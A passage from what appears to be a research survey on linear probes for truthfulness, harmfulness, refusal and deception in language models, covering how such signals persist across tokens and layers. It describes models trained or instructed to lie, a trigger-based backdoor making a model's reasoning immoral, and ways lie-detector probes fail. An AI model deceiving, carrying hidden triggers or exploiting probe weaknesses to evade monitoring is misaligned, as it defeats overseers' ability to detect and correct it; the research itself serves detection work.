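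A permutation test does not catch any of these shortcuts, because it tests only whether the activations are related to the label, not why. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive problems. It was 100% accurate, and none of 5,000 shuffles did as well. However, each kind of problem came from a different benchmark, so the probe could have recognised the benchmark instead. When Sahoo and colleagues removed everything that the benchmark's identity could linearly explain, along with other features of the format, accuracy fell to chance. They conclude that the probe had detected only format. That conclusion is too strong, because each benchmark matched exactly one label, so removing the benchmark's identity also removed the label, whatever the probe had learned. To separate the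 two explanations, researchers need sources that each contain every label.

The same worry applies to deception. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on lies about one subject detected lies about two others with an AUROC of 1.000 in all six combinations. According to the paper, the probes may have learned the prompt template that produced the lies.

Other controls test how well a probe can perform without a signal. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) trains a second probe on shuffled labels at every layer. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) fits probes to random numbers in place of activations, to the untrained model's activations, and to a record of which tokens the prompt contains. These controls test different explanations for a probe's accuracy, so passing one does not make the others unnecessary.

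### Neighbouring tokens resemble each other anyway

A probe trained at token 30 will usually work at token 31, whatever it detects. *LoRA-Drop* (2026) found that activations at adjacent tokens had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.95 through much of the depth of several models, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 that they are perpendicular. Raw cosines can be high because all of a model's activations share a large common component. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, removed the average activation first and still found correlations, which extended over longer stretches of text in deeper layers. They attribute this largely to features of the text that persist over many tokens.

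The band along the diagonal should therefore be wider in deeper layers for almost any property, so its width means little without a comparison. The natural control is a probe for a neutral label, such as whether the prompt mentions a country. If a refusal probe and a country probe from the same layer both work up to 12 tokens away, the width of the band isn't specific to refusal. For a fair comparison, the two probes should have similar scores on the diagonal, because a stronger signal can still be detected after its direction has rotated further.

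Tsatsos applied the same idea to the change from a model to its successor. When the successor was trained on another model's reasoning, the direction for harmful requests rotated about as much as 38 control directions built from labels unrelated to safety.

Adjacent layers also resemble each other because each one adds to a running total. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) found that most individual numbers in the activations are highly correlated from one layer to the next. So a layer-by-layer matrix needs a neutral comparison too.

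### Reading the shapes in a transformer

A square can appear even if the model is not retaining something it computed earlier. If a reply keeps mentioning explosives, each new token provides new evidence of harm, so a probe for harm will score well everywhere. To separate retained information from new evidence, researchers can give harmful and harmless prompts the same continuation, word for word. Any difference at the later tokens then has to come from the earlier text.

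A narrow diagonal suggests a changing code only if the text-only baseline scores low and a probe trained at either position fails at the other. Otherwise, the pattern may reflect changing words or a noisy probe at one of the positions.

If the diagonal is near 0.5, the signal may still be readable from several tokens together. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tried to predict a model's final answer from points throughout its reasoning. Linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance at any layer or position, but probes succeeded when they combined many tokens and gave more weight to the relevant ones. A temporal generalization matrix would have shown almost no signal.

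Scores below 0.5 again point to a reversal. *Representations in Motion* (2026) found that when models followed an instruction to lie, the direction for factual truth in their later layers was nearly opposite to the one in the control condition. A probe trained in the control condition and then frozen would rank true and false statements backwards in those layers. A reversal can also mean that the probe never measured the property it was named for. Jayabahu points out that two properties may fit the training labels equally well and differ only in the test data.

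Reversals can also come from the cross-validation. If the activations of 50 positive and 50 negative examples contain no information about their class, and each example is tested with a probe trained on the other 99, the probe can learn only how common each class is. It gives every positive example a score of 49/99 and every negative one 50/99, so the AUROC over all the examples is 0. Researchers avoid this by using larger test sets with the same balance of classes as the training set, and by computing the AUROC separately for each test set.

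### Diagonals, rows and full matrices

Almost nobody has published a full token-by-token matrix for truthfulness, harmfulness, refusal or deception. Published lie detectors typically use one fixed rule for which tokens to read. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) re-created several of them, including one probe trained on the last token of a statement, another on the last token of the assistant's answer, and a third on all tokens of a response except the final five. Studies that compare positions mostly train a new probe at each one, which gives only the matrix's diagonal.

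In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) trained a small model that reasons in six vectors before it answers. One trigger in the prompt made its reasoning immoral while its answers stayed moral, and a second trigger let it give immoral answers. Ramjee trained a separate probe at each of the six positions on prompts with the second trigger, then tested it at the same position on prompts without that trigger. The AUROC fell from 0.951 at the first position to 0.651 at the sixth, and Ramjee concludes that the misaligned reasoning is concentrated early. But the signal might instead have taken a different form at the later positions when the second trigger was absent. Refitting the probes on prompts without that trigger would show how much signal was left, and testing the first position's probe at the other five would show whether the signal kept the same form across positions.

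A single row of the matrix shows how long one frozen probe keeps working. Explaining why its score drops also requires the diagonal, which holds the scores of probes refitted at each position. The row and the diagonal need only two scores per position and cover most of what someone building a monitor needs to know. The full matrix also shows whether training at another position would have produced a longer-lasting probe, and whether an early code returns later.

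Some studies have only a few off-diagonal cells. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) trained probes on prompts that instructed a model to deceive, then tested them on replies in which a model deceived spontaneously. Accuracy was 0.500 at layer 20 and 0.873 at layer 35. Both the position and the kind of deception changed between training and testing, so either or both could explain the failure at layer 20.

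Full matrices exist along other axes. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trains truthfulness probes on each dataset and tests them on the others, where one probe's AUROC falls to about 0.28. For deception, the closest thing to a matrix over time is in *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), but it compares averages over overlapping stretches of an agent's work, so the overlap produces some of the matrix's uniformity.

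| Study | Signal | What the researchers compared | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramjee | Misaligned reasoning | Six positions, a new probe at each | Diagonal only |
| *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* | Preferences | Positions, a new probe at each; layers, with frozen probes | Diagonal for positions, full matrix for layers |
| *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* | Deception | Prompt tokens with reply tokens | One off-diagonal cell per layer |
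| Kniazev and Fijalkow | State of a Sudoku grid | One anchor token with all later ones; layers with layers | Single row for positions, full matrix for layers |
| *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* | Truthfulness | Datasets | Full matrix, but not over positions |
| Li and colleagues | Deception by agents | Eight overlapping windows of steps | Full matrix, but not over single tokens |

The two matrices over layers show a similar pattern. In the Sudoku model, probes from layers 1 to 3 failed at all later layers, while those from layers 4 to 7 were nearly interchangeable. In Gemma, the preference probes formed an early group (layers 2 to 17) and a late group (layers 29 to 59), and they transferred poorly between groups. A researcher who can test only a few layers would therefore do better to spread them across the model's depth than to choose several adjacent layers from the middle.

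## How does a signal get from one token to the next?

A neuron's activity influences what it does next, because its voltage takes time to decay and its output returns to it through loops of other neurons. The brain can therefore hold information without new input. In a transformer, however, the residual stream at each token starts with only the vector for that token's ID and nothing from the previous position. If a probe finds the same signal at positions 17 and 30, the model must have written it at each position separately.

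What the model does keep is a cache. At every token, each layer computes a key and a value from the activation. The key helps to determine how much weight later tokens give to this position, and the value is what they receive from it. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) treats this key-value cache as the model's internal state, since the past affects new tokens only through it. It is an odd kind of state, though, because the text fully determines it. Deleting the cache and running the text again gives the same result. (Interventions break this link. A steering vector also changes the stored keys and values, which is one reason that steering can outlast its application.)

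Signals also travel only upwards through the layers. Attention in layer 21 uses the activations that layer 20 produced, so a signal that first appears in the output of layer 20 at one token can't reach a later token below layer 21. Each further relay to another token takes at least one more layer. Loops in the brain don't have this limit, but a transformer can return a signal from its top layer to its bottom layer only through the token it produces.

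### Three routes and their matrices

Take a model that reads a harmful request and then refuses it. Tokens in the middle of the refusal could carry a signal of harm or refusal for three reasons:

- **Stored result:** the model worked out at one token, say the end of the instruction, that the request is harmful, and later tokens fetch that conclusion through attention.
- **Recomputation:** later tokens attend to the words of the request and work out the harm again. This also uses the cache, but it draws on the words and not on the conclusion.
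- **Visible text:** the model has already written "Sorry", and later tokens can tell from that word that this is a refusal.

For a stored result, suppose the activation at the source token contains the signal c·u, where c is +1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones. Leaving out rescaling, an attention head that looks back at the source adds

a(t) · c · Mu

to the activation at position t. The attention weight a(t) varies with the position, but the matrix M does not. All positions that use this head therefore get the signal along the same direction, Mu, and form a square in the temporal generalization matrix. However, Mu may point somewhere quite different from u, so a probe trained at the source can fail on the whole square. If different heads fetch the signal at different positions, or tokens pass on copies of copies, the direction changes and the matrix looks more like a diagonal.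 Heads can also work against a signal, as those that suppress refusal do.

The matrix alone can't identify the route. Recomputation also tends to give a square, because the same weights process mostly the same words at each position. When the signal comes from visible text, it starts at the first telling word, and the matrix can take either shape, depending on whether the probes detect particular words or the refusal as a whole.

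Researchers can use interventions to distinguish the routes. They can block attention from the reply to chosen tokens, replace the reply with different words, or patch the cache (copy in the source token's keys and values from another run without changing the text). If only one route were at work, the signal in the middle of the reply would respond as follows.

| Route | Block attention to the source token | Block attention to the request's words | Replace the reply | Patch the source token's cache |
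|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored result | Lost | Kept | Kept | Follows the patch |
| Recomputation | Kept | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| Visible text | Kept | Kept | Follows the new reply | Kept |

### Blocking, replacing and patching in practice

Blocking access to a source token has to begin right after that token, because tokens processed while a piece of text is visible can keep its information after the text is hidden (*Positions Are Not Facts*, 2026). In *Thinking Outside the Box*, DeLise and Cromelin (2026) measured how much of this information survives. Five models read a secret code, some filler and a question about the code, while the cache kept only the latest 512 tokens. When only the final token could not access the code's cache entry, the models picked the right code from four options in 32% to 100% of trials. When the cache was recomputed from the text of the last 512 tokens, without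 the code, accuracy was at chance.

In that test, most of the question's words could still attend to the code, so they may have retrieved it directly. When the definition of the code was longer and the last nine tokens could not attend to the code, nearly the whole question fell within those nine tokens. Mistral 7B and Muse Glimmer 30B still scored 89% and 96%, while two small Qwen models were near chance. Both successful models use sliding-window attention by design, so they may have learned to pass information from one token to another.

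Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, tested how blocking attention affects probes that detect false answers. In 12 models, they stopped all later tokens from attending to the key words of the question, such as "South Carolina" and "capital", in every layer up to the probe's layer. The probe's classification flipped for some answers, while its score barely changed for others. Blocking attention to random words of the question had little effect.

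They sorted the answers into two groups by whether the verdict flipped, which guarantees some of the difference between the groups. More convincing evidence comes from a separate test in which they ran the answers through the model without the questions. Scores shifted substantially for the answers whose verdict had flipped and stayed nearly the same for the others. So the same probe can depend on the question for one answer and on the answer's own text for another. Dependence on the question was more common for well-known subjects.

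Patching shows whether the model uses a stored result. Wu and Shomali (2026), in *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*, gave Llama-3.1-8B the values of a few variables and told it to swap two of them. They then replaced the cached entries for the instruction with entries from a prompt with different values. The model gave the other prompt's result in 1.3% of cases. In 82%, it gave the answer that matched the values in the visible text, so it had recomputed the swap.

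But the instruction's cache entries contained information about the result. Wu and Shomali trained a small add-on that changed only how the model reads the cache, with the original values hidden. In the same patching test, the modified model returned the other prompt's result in 44% to 48% of cases. So a probe on the instruction's tokens could find a result that the model stores but hardly uses.

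In other cases, the model does use what it stored. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) describes a model choosing between the answers 17 and 15, which both begin with the token "1". The experiment changed an activation just before the answer, then exchanged cached entries from that position while keeping the text through the "1" the same. Exchanging only the values produced about 54% of the effect on the rest of the answer, and exchanging only the keys produced about 14%.

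### A truth signal in a toy transformer

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, 2025) built a transformer small enough to show how a truth signal forms and where it goes. Each training text consists of two statements in four tokens, x y x′ y′. For example, x could be "the capital of France", y "Paris", x′ "Churchill's nationality" and y′ "British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. The truth of the first statement therefore helps the model predict whether the second attribute will be correct.

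In a collection of news articles, two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict, which gives some support to this setup. With many possible attributes, knowing whether the text is truthful reduces uncertainty about y′ by up to 1 bit when ρ is 0.5, but by only about 0.08 bits when ρ is 0.99.

In the simplest version, every token has its own input coordinate and its own output coordinate, and a single attention layer gives equal weight to all tokens so far. Training shapes the value matrix so that a subject and its correct attribute cancel. With all strengths set to 1, the values of x and y add up to:

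−in(x) + in(subject that y belongs to) + out(correct attribute of x) − out(y)

For France and Paris, this is zero. For France and Rome, it is −in(France) + in(Italy) + out(Paris) − out(Rome), a vector of length 2.

A linear probe can't use this difference directly. Its score for the sum is one number for the subject plus another for the attribute. The scores of the two true statements, France–Paris and Italy–Rome, therefore add up to the same total as those of the two false ones, France–Rome and Italy–Paris, so no threshold can separate the true statements from the false ones.

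Normalization solves the problem by dividing each activation by its length. The activation at y also contains in(y) and a marker for the second position, each of length 1. A true statement adds nothing to these, so the length is √2. Because attention averages over two tokens, a false statement adds half of the vector above, which makes the length √3. After division, the position marker is 0.71 in true statements and 0.58 in false ones, so a probe only has to read this coordinate. The same rescaling makes the model more confident about y′ after a true statement.

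Ravfogel and colleagues then trained all the parameters of a one-layer model, with 512 subjects and ρ = 0.99. The model memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches, but a linear probe could not detect truth until about 7,500 batches, and even then only after normalization. At around the same time, the model learned to lower the probability of the correct attribute after a false statement.

The model uses the signal at x′, where it predicts y′. A one-layer model has to compute the signal there by attending from x′ to both x and y, and the signal at y can be much weaker. In four of five training runs with three layers, y attended to x and to itself in the first layer, which made truth readable at y. In the second layer, x′ attended to y and copied the signal, which then lasted through the last layer. A model can therefore learn the same task by recomputing the signal at x′ or by copying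 a stored result from y. Ravfogel and colleagues trained separate probes at y and x′, so their results don't show whether the copied signal kept the same direction.

They think this is one possible mechanism and probably not the only one. Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, does at least behave similarly. Putting two false sentences before a statement, instead of two true ones, made the correct final word about 4.5 times less likely. Adding the false-to-true direction in layer 11 tended to make the correct word more likely again.

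### The predictable and the new part of an activation

The toy model has only four tokens. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) studied how activations change over hundreds of tokens in two pretrained models. The number of dimensions needed to describe the activations grew steadily with position, which suggests that later tokens hold more information. The preceding 500 activations could account for up to 80% of the variance of the current one. Some of that would be expected by chance, since 500 random directions would account for about a fifth of the variance in a model with 2,304 numbers per activation, such as Gemma-2-2B.

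Temporal Feature Analysis splits each activation into a predictable part and a new part. The predictable part is a weighted mixture of information from earlier activations. A learned attention step sets the weights using the current activation, so "predictable" is slightly too strong a word. The new part represents what remains with a few directions from a large learned dictionary, as in a sparse autoencoder, a common tool for breaking activations down into interpretable features.

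In Gemma-2-2B, the predictable part made up 74% to 81% of the reconstruction by length but explained only 11% to 17% of the variance. The new part explained about 65%. These figures are consistent with a predictable part that is large but changes little from token to token. Lubana and colleagues also divided the activations into slow and fast components with equal energy. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the predictable part scored 0.75 with the slow component and 0.18 with the fast one, while the new part scored 0.19 with the slow component and 0.75 with the fast one.

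In 50 synthetic stories, the predictable parts of two tokens were much more alike when the tokens belonged to the same event, so a table of similarities between all pairs of tokens showed blocks that ended where the event changed. In chats, the predictable part also separated the user's tokens from the assistant's. This suggests that a signal in the predictable part would appear as blocks that end at a change of event or speaker, while a signal in the new part would appear as a narrow diagonal. Refusal probes often come from the post-instruction tokens, which are right at a change of speaker, so they may sit on the edge of a block.

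This is only weak evidence, because overall similarity depends on the largest components of the activations and a probe may use a small one. Lubana and colleagues also did not test truthfulness, harmfulness or refusal. The split worked best in the middle layers, and the new part dominated about 80% of the way through the layers of a Llama model.

### How long do features last?

Cagnetta and Acevedo, who traced the correlations between activations to lasting properties of the text, such as its topic, call these properties latent variables. They center and rescale the activations φ at one layer and compute

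c(τ) = average of φ(T − τ) · φ(T)

where T is a reference position and τ is the distance back from it. A variable raises c(τ) only if both positions encode it along similar directions. If it turns by 90°, it contributes nothing, just as if the model had lost it. The measure is therefore similar to testing a frozen probe without a refitted one for comparison. Cagnetta and Acevedo note that nothing forces a model to keep the direction the same.

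To check their explanation, they trained a five-layer transformer on texts with a known structure. A hidden symbol produces a pair of symbols, each of those produces another pair, and so on, until there are 32 tokens. Hidden symbols at different levels govern 2, 4, 8 or 16 tokens. In layer 3, the symbol for tokens 17 to 24 accounted for 90% of the activation's variance at position 24, 79% at position 25 and 2.6% at position 31. The symbol for tokens 1 to 8 faded in the same way and was gone at position 16, where the larger unit that contained it ended. The model appears to keep a summary only while it helps predict what comes next. As a result, c(τ) falls in steps, such as a 24-fold drop between distances 7 and 8 in layer 3.

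Researchers counted how many tokens in a row each sparse autoencoder feature stayed active on ordinary text in five language models. Features lasted longer in higher layers, but most were still brief, though a few lasted for tens of tokens. Among the 1,000 most active features at each layer of Gemma 2 2B, the average rose from 1.1 tokens in the bottom layer to only 1.8 in higher layers. When the researchers shuffled the tokens within each text, the average stayed between 1.1 and 1.3, so the increase isn't just due to features being active more often.

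Removing one long-lasting feature reduced the correlations within its stretch of text by 3% to 13%, depending on the model. Removing a feature that was active at the start but did not last changed the correlations by at most 0.7%. In the one case that Cagnetta and Acevedo checked, the long-lasting features also had about four times the squared length, which could explain part of their larger effect.

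At long distances, c(τ) levels off instead of falling to zero, and the plateau is higher in deeper layers. The plateau remained after the shuffling, so it comes from a component that all tokens of a text share. A probe that picks up this component would produce one large square across the whole text, even if it had learned only the topic. Without the shared component, the correlations stop growing about halfway through the model's layers.

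We should therefore expect a diagonal by default for details of the current word, and a square for properties that stay relevant to the coming text. The harmfulness of a request matters throughout the reply, so a lasting code for it would be useful. The truth of a statement may help only a little in predicting the next statement, as in the toy model with ρ = 0.99. Squares are also more likely in the middle layers than in the top ones. In the last layer of Cagnetta and Acevedo's synthetic model, the lasting codes had mostly disappeared, and information about upcoming tokens had replaced them.

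## Where does a truthfulness signal appear in a statement or an answer?

If a model keeps a truth signal only while it is useful, the signal should be clearest near the words that determine whether a statement is true. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) reports roughly this pattern when models answer questions.

### The peak at the answer

They had four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters write free-form answers to questions from ten datasets, and labeled each answer right or wrong. They then trained linear probes to predict the label, with a separate probe for each layer and token from the end of the question to the end of the reply. They were most interested in the exact answer, which they define as the tokens that, if changed, would alter whether the answer is correct, regardless of the text that follows. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an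 iconic city", the exact answer is "Hartford". They used a language model to pick out these tokens.

The signal was strong just after the question, weakened as the reply began, peaked at the exact answer and rose again towards the end, though not as high. These are the AUROCs for two of the models on three datasets:

| Model | Dataset | End of question | Last exact answer token | Last token of reply |
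|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b-Instruct | TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Mistral-7b-Instruct | Winobias (common sense) | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Mistral-7b-Instruct | Math | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Llama3-8b-Instruct | TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Llama3-8b-Instruct | Winobias | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Llama3-8b-Instruct | Math | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

The size of the peak varies a lot. Probing at the answer instead of the last token raises AUROC by 0.18 for Mistral on Math, but by only 0.02 for Llama on TriviaQA. Some of the signal can also be detected without a probe. The lowest score Llama gave any token of its exact answer during generation detected errors on Math with an AUROC of 0.89.

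At the end of the question there is no answer yet, so the probe can't be detecting whether one is correct. Orgad and colleagues suggest that it detects how well the model can answer that kind of question. The same could be true of the peak, since a probe that detects hard questions would do well at any position. But another of their experiments is evidence against this. They sampled 30 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest probe score. This raised accuracy on all three datasets they tried, in some cases by 30 to 40 percentage points where the model had shown no preference for the right answer. The question's difficulty is the same for all 30 answers, so the probe score must depend on something about the answer.

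The truthfulness signal is clearest once the model has generated the whole answer and processed it as input. Truthfulness was easier to detect at the last token of the exact answer than at the first, or at the token before the answer, whose activation produces the answer's first token. The token after the answer worked about as well as the last one.

Each of these scores comes from a separate probe, trained and tested at the same position, and Orgad and colleagues even chose the best layer separately for each position. The scores therefore fill in only the diagonal of a temporal generalization matrix. A single direction that fades after the question and returns at the answer would give the same curve as two unrelated signals, one for the difficulty of the question and one for the correctness of the answer. The experiment with 30 answers makes two signals more likely. Applying the end-of-question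 probe, unchanged, at the exact answer would test this directly.

### Is the last token of a statement a good place to read?

Studies of ready-made statements, rather than answers, have mostly looked for the signal at the last token, usually the full stop. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that the signal doesn't necessarily persist that far. They split a statement such as "The city of Riga is in Latvia" into a part that can't yet be true or false ("The city of Riga is in") and the part that makes it true or false ("Latvia").

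Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained their own probe, sAwMIL, on all the tokens of a statement, although only the statement as a whole has a label. A first classifier scores tokens by how well they distinguish, say, true statements from all others. Tokens that score highest and are in the settling part become positive examples for a second classifier, and all other tokens become negative examples. They trained one such probe for true statements, one for false ones and one for statements that are neither, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", where both names are invented.

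In tests of 16 models on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, ordinary last-token probes did much worse when they scored every token of a statement and the highest score decided the verdict. The probes confidently classified tokens such as "the", "city" and "of", which come before the statement has claimed anything that could be true or false. A probe trained at the full stop is likely to have the same problem when it is run over a whole text.

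This is a weaker argument against reading at the last token. A probe trained only on full stops can't be expected to give "city" a neutral score. A three-way probe trained only on last tokens did about as well as sAwMIL when it was applied at the last token. The simpler probes seem to do poorly there mainly because they have no category for statements that are neither true nor false. sAwMIL also accepts positive examples only from the settling part, so much of the answer to where the signal is was already built into its training.

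Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that the "true" and "false" directions were not exact opposites, as they would be if statements about invented places lay midway between true and false ones on a single line. A low score for truth therefore doesn't have to mean falsehood. They then took the "true" direction, learned largely from words like "Latvia", and added it at the last token before the word that settles whether the statement is true. This affected the probability of the correct word differently from that of a random word of the same length, with a standardized effect of 0.44, compared with 0.16 for a direction from a simple difference of means. So a direction learned at one token had some influence at the token before it, which is some of the little evidence available on whether truth signals carry over between positions.

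### Two sources for one reading

The signal at the answer can come from the question or from the answer's own text. Luo and colleagues found this by blocking attention to the key words of the question, as the last section described. The probe's prediction depended on the question for some answers and on the answer's text for others. They confirmed the division by replacing the question's subject with one from another question, which flipped the prediction far more often for the question-dependent answers. Those answers were also more often correct.

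Without any blocking, probes trained on the activations distinguished the two kinds of answer with AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.93 in three models. Luo and colleagues call this self-awareness. A more modest explanation is that the activations reflect how well known the subject is, and question-dependent answers tend to be about well-known subjects.

The distinction helps detect false answers whichever explanation is right. On the Natural Questions dataset, an ordinary probe on Llama-3-8B detected false answers with an AUROC of 0.70. Two specialized probes, weighted by the probe that tells the kinds apart, reached 0.75. Adjusting how strongly the answer attends to the question, depending on the kind, reached 0.79. On PopQA, which asks about more and less famous people and things, the three figures were 0.89, 0.92 and 0.94.

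For the answers that don't depend on the question, a text-only baseline would show how much of the signal requires looking inside the model.

### Why early layers get negation backwards

A truth probe can measure different things at different layers, even at the same token. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) trained probes at the full stop in every layer of four models. On sentences like "The city of Paris is in France", the probes for Llama-3.1-8B were nearly perfect from layer 4. When applied to negated sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they almost always ranked false sentences above true ones. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of sentence.

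A little algebra shows how this can happen. Following a model that Bürger and colleagues proposed in 2024, write the activation at the full stop as an average plus

τg + τqs

where τ is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and q is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The vector g is a general truth direction, and s is a direction whose meaning depends on whether the sentence contains "not". Among affirmative sentences, the averages of the true and the false ones differ by 2(g + s), so a difference-of-means probe learns g + s. Among negated sentences, they differ by 2(g − s). The separation that the frozen probe finds there is proportional to

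(g + s) · (g − s) = |g|² − |s|²

The probe works on negated sentences if g is longer than s, performs at chance if they are equally long, and ranks false sentences above true ones if s is longer.

The measurements fit this well. At layer 7, s accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and g for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers g accounted for more than s. Bürger and colleagues described the two directions only at layer 12, so they seem to have measured the model partway through the shift from s to g.

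The early layers probably register whether the city and the country belong together, much as the toy transformer described earlier did with a subject and its attribute, and "not" takes effect in later layers. If so, the reversed probe detected a match between the two names rather than truth. A match makes an affirmative sentence true and a negated one false.

The signal also appears in deeper layers when a model has to calculate. The truth of "37 + 15 = 52" became readable in deeper layers than the truth of a statement about where Paris is, and so did the truth of statements about how many of five cities are in Germany. A probe trained on statements that count two cities missed most of the signal in those that count five, with an AUROC of only 0.57, while a refitted probe reached 0.82. Poulis and colleagues suspect that models check two cities by comparing them directly, without counting.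 Even refitted probes worked poorly on statements with three arithmetic operations, but they read only the last token and may have missed a signal elsewhere in the expression.

The wording around a statement also affects the truth signal. Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each sentence and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the truth directions with and without this instruction were nearly perpendicular, and in some layers probes trained without the instruction did much worse on prompts that included it. The instruction also changed the probed token from a full stop to a colon, but a control that ended both prompts with a full stop gave consistent results in the layers where truth was readable.

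### When the model has orders to lie

A truth probe may fail in a new context because the model no longer carries the information in readable form, or because the signal has reversed or moved to another direction. Comparing frozen and refitted probes can distinguish these cases.

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, told models to be dishonest and to judge statements incorrectly, answering only "True" or "False". Llama-3.1-8B often complied, and its accuracy on simple affirmative statements dropped from 97% under an honest prompt to 10%. Other models complied less often, and Mistral-7B still answered 92% correctly. Linear probes on the last token before the answer in Llama and Gemma-2-9B could predict which answer the model was supposed to give under honest, neutral and dishonest prompts. The probes worked best around layer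 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma.

Information about the truth was therefore not lost, because with only two possible answers, the instruction to lie makes the required answer the opposite of the true one, and a probe that can read one can read the other. This does not show whether the signal reversed or moved. Long and colleagues conclude that a single dividing plane works under all three prompts and that later layers then select the opposite word. But they trained a new probe for each prompt, so they did not test whether one plane works for all three. Their analysis of sparse autoencoder features also found the largest differences between honest and dishonest prompts in Llama around layers 10 to 15, which is early for a change that supposedly happens when the model chooses a word. *Representations in Motion* found near-opposite truth directions in later layers, which suggests that the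 signal reverses there.

Jayabahu built a game that separates truth from the required answer. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should reveal it to a user who claims to be an ally and give the opposite value to a rival. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change at random from trial to trial, so neither letter stands for truth. The probes read the last token of the prompt.

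On the ally trials, the true bit and the required answer are always equal, so a probe trained only on these trials could be tracking either one, however much ally data is used. On the rival trials the two are opposites, so a probe with an AUROC of *a* for the true bit has an AUROC of 1 − *a* for the required answer. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

The effect was extreme in a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned through rewards to lie to rivals on every trial in the evaluation. In the last layer, the probe trained on ally trials detected the true bit on rival trials with an AUROC of 0.006. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. The two probes differ by more than their sign, since a reversed version of the first would fail on ally trials. The angle between such pairs of probes was about 55° in four of the reward-trained models. In earlier layers, the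 ally-trained probe also detected the true bit perfectly. The true bit therefore stayed detectable throughout, but in the later layers the ally-trained probe appears to have tracked the required answer instead.

This is strong evidence that a reversed score doesn't prove a loss. It is weaker evidence about anything like a belief, because the prompt states the bit and the probe may be detecting a copy of it. In another version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. The mixed probe was then at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in deeper layers, which is evidence against simple copying, but none of the models lied reliably in that version. The mixed probe also had about twice as much training data as the other probe, including labeled lies, which someone building a monitor may not have.

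### Frozen and refitted probes can disagree on the same trials

Jayabahu also gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 variants of a system prompt about how to treat rivals. A single frozen probe, trained on the ally trials of one reference prompt, detected the true bit on the rival trials of all 14 variants, with AUROCs from 0.875 to 1.000. New probes, each trained on one variant's ally trials, scored from 0.080 to 1.000 on that variant's rival trials. The frozen probe's high scores suggest that the prompts did not reverse the signal, even where a new probe scored far below 0.5. For one variant, both probes were perfect on held-out ally trials, but on rival trials the new probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986.

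Refitting had created the apparent reversal, because the new probe learned only from allies and was then tested on rivals. Refitted probes are still valid in a temporal generalization matrix, where each one learns from labeled examples of the condition in which it is tested. A refitted probe is a fair measure of what is readable only if its training data include the kinds of cases it is tested on.

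Freezing a probe doesn't guarantee a reliable result either. When Jayabahu trained mixed probes on the version with a stated bit and applied them to the version with an inferred bit, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282 in the reward-trained Gemma model. Refitted probes reached 1.000 by layer 24, so the information was present but in a different form.

### Context that supports or contradicts the model

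Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, tested a milder change of context than an order to lie. They gave four models statements with and without accompanying text, such as a fact-check or a film synopsis. They defined a "truth vector" as the difference between the activations that lead to a true completion and those that lead to a false one, and measured how far it turned when they added the text.

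In the early layers, the vectors with and without context were nearly perpendicular. The angle between them was smallest in the middle layers, around layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, but never reached zero. After that, it mostly stayed level, though it grew again for some datasets. Context that contradicted what the model had learned in training turned the vector further than context that agreed with it. Adding context generally made the vector longer, which suggests that the information changed form rather than faded.

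It is less clear that the information concerns truth. Adarsh and colleagues got the two completions by telling the model to support the statement in one prompt and refute it in another, and used the truth label only to decide which activation to subtract from which. Swapping a statement's label would reverse its vector both with and without context, so the angle between the two vectors and their lengths would stay the same. The results would therefore be the same if every label were wrong. They describe how context changes the contrast between supporting and refuting a claim, which may or may not be how the model separates true claims from false ones.

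### A conversation can turn the signal around

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, by Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), reports the most striking changes. They replayed conversations to Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, and at various points added a yes-or-no question with either "Yes" or "No" as the answer. They read the activation at the answer, so they could score both the true and the false answer to every question. A question's margin is the probe's score for the true answer minus its score for the false one, so a negative margin means that the false answer scored higher.

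Lampinen and colleagues trained a probe on basic questions without any conversation. Telling the model that it was "opposite day" and showing it two examples of reversed answers was enough to turn the probe's margins negative. They suspected that the probe had learned which answer was appropriate, so they trained a new one on questions from both ordinary and opposite-day prompts. This approach is similar to Jayabahu's mixed training.

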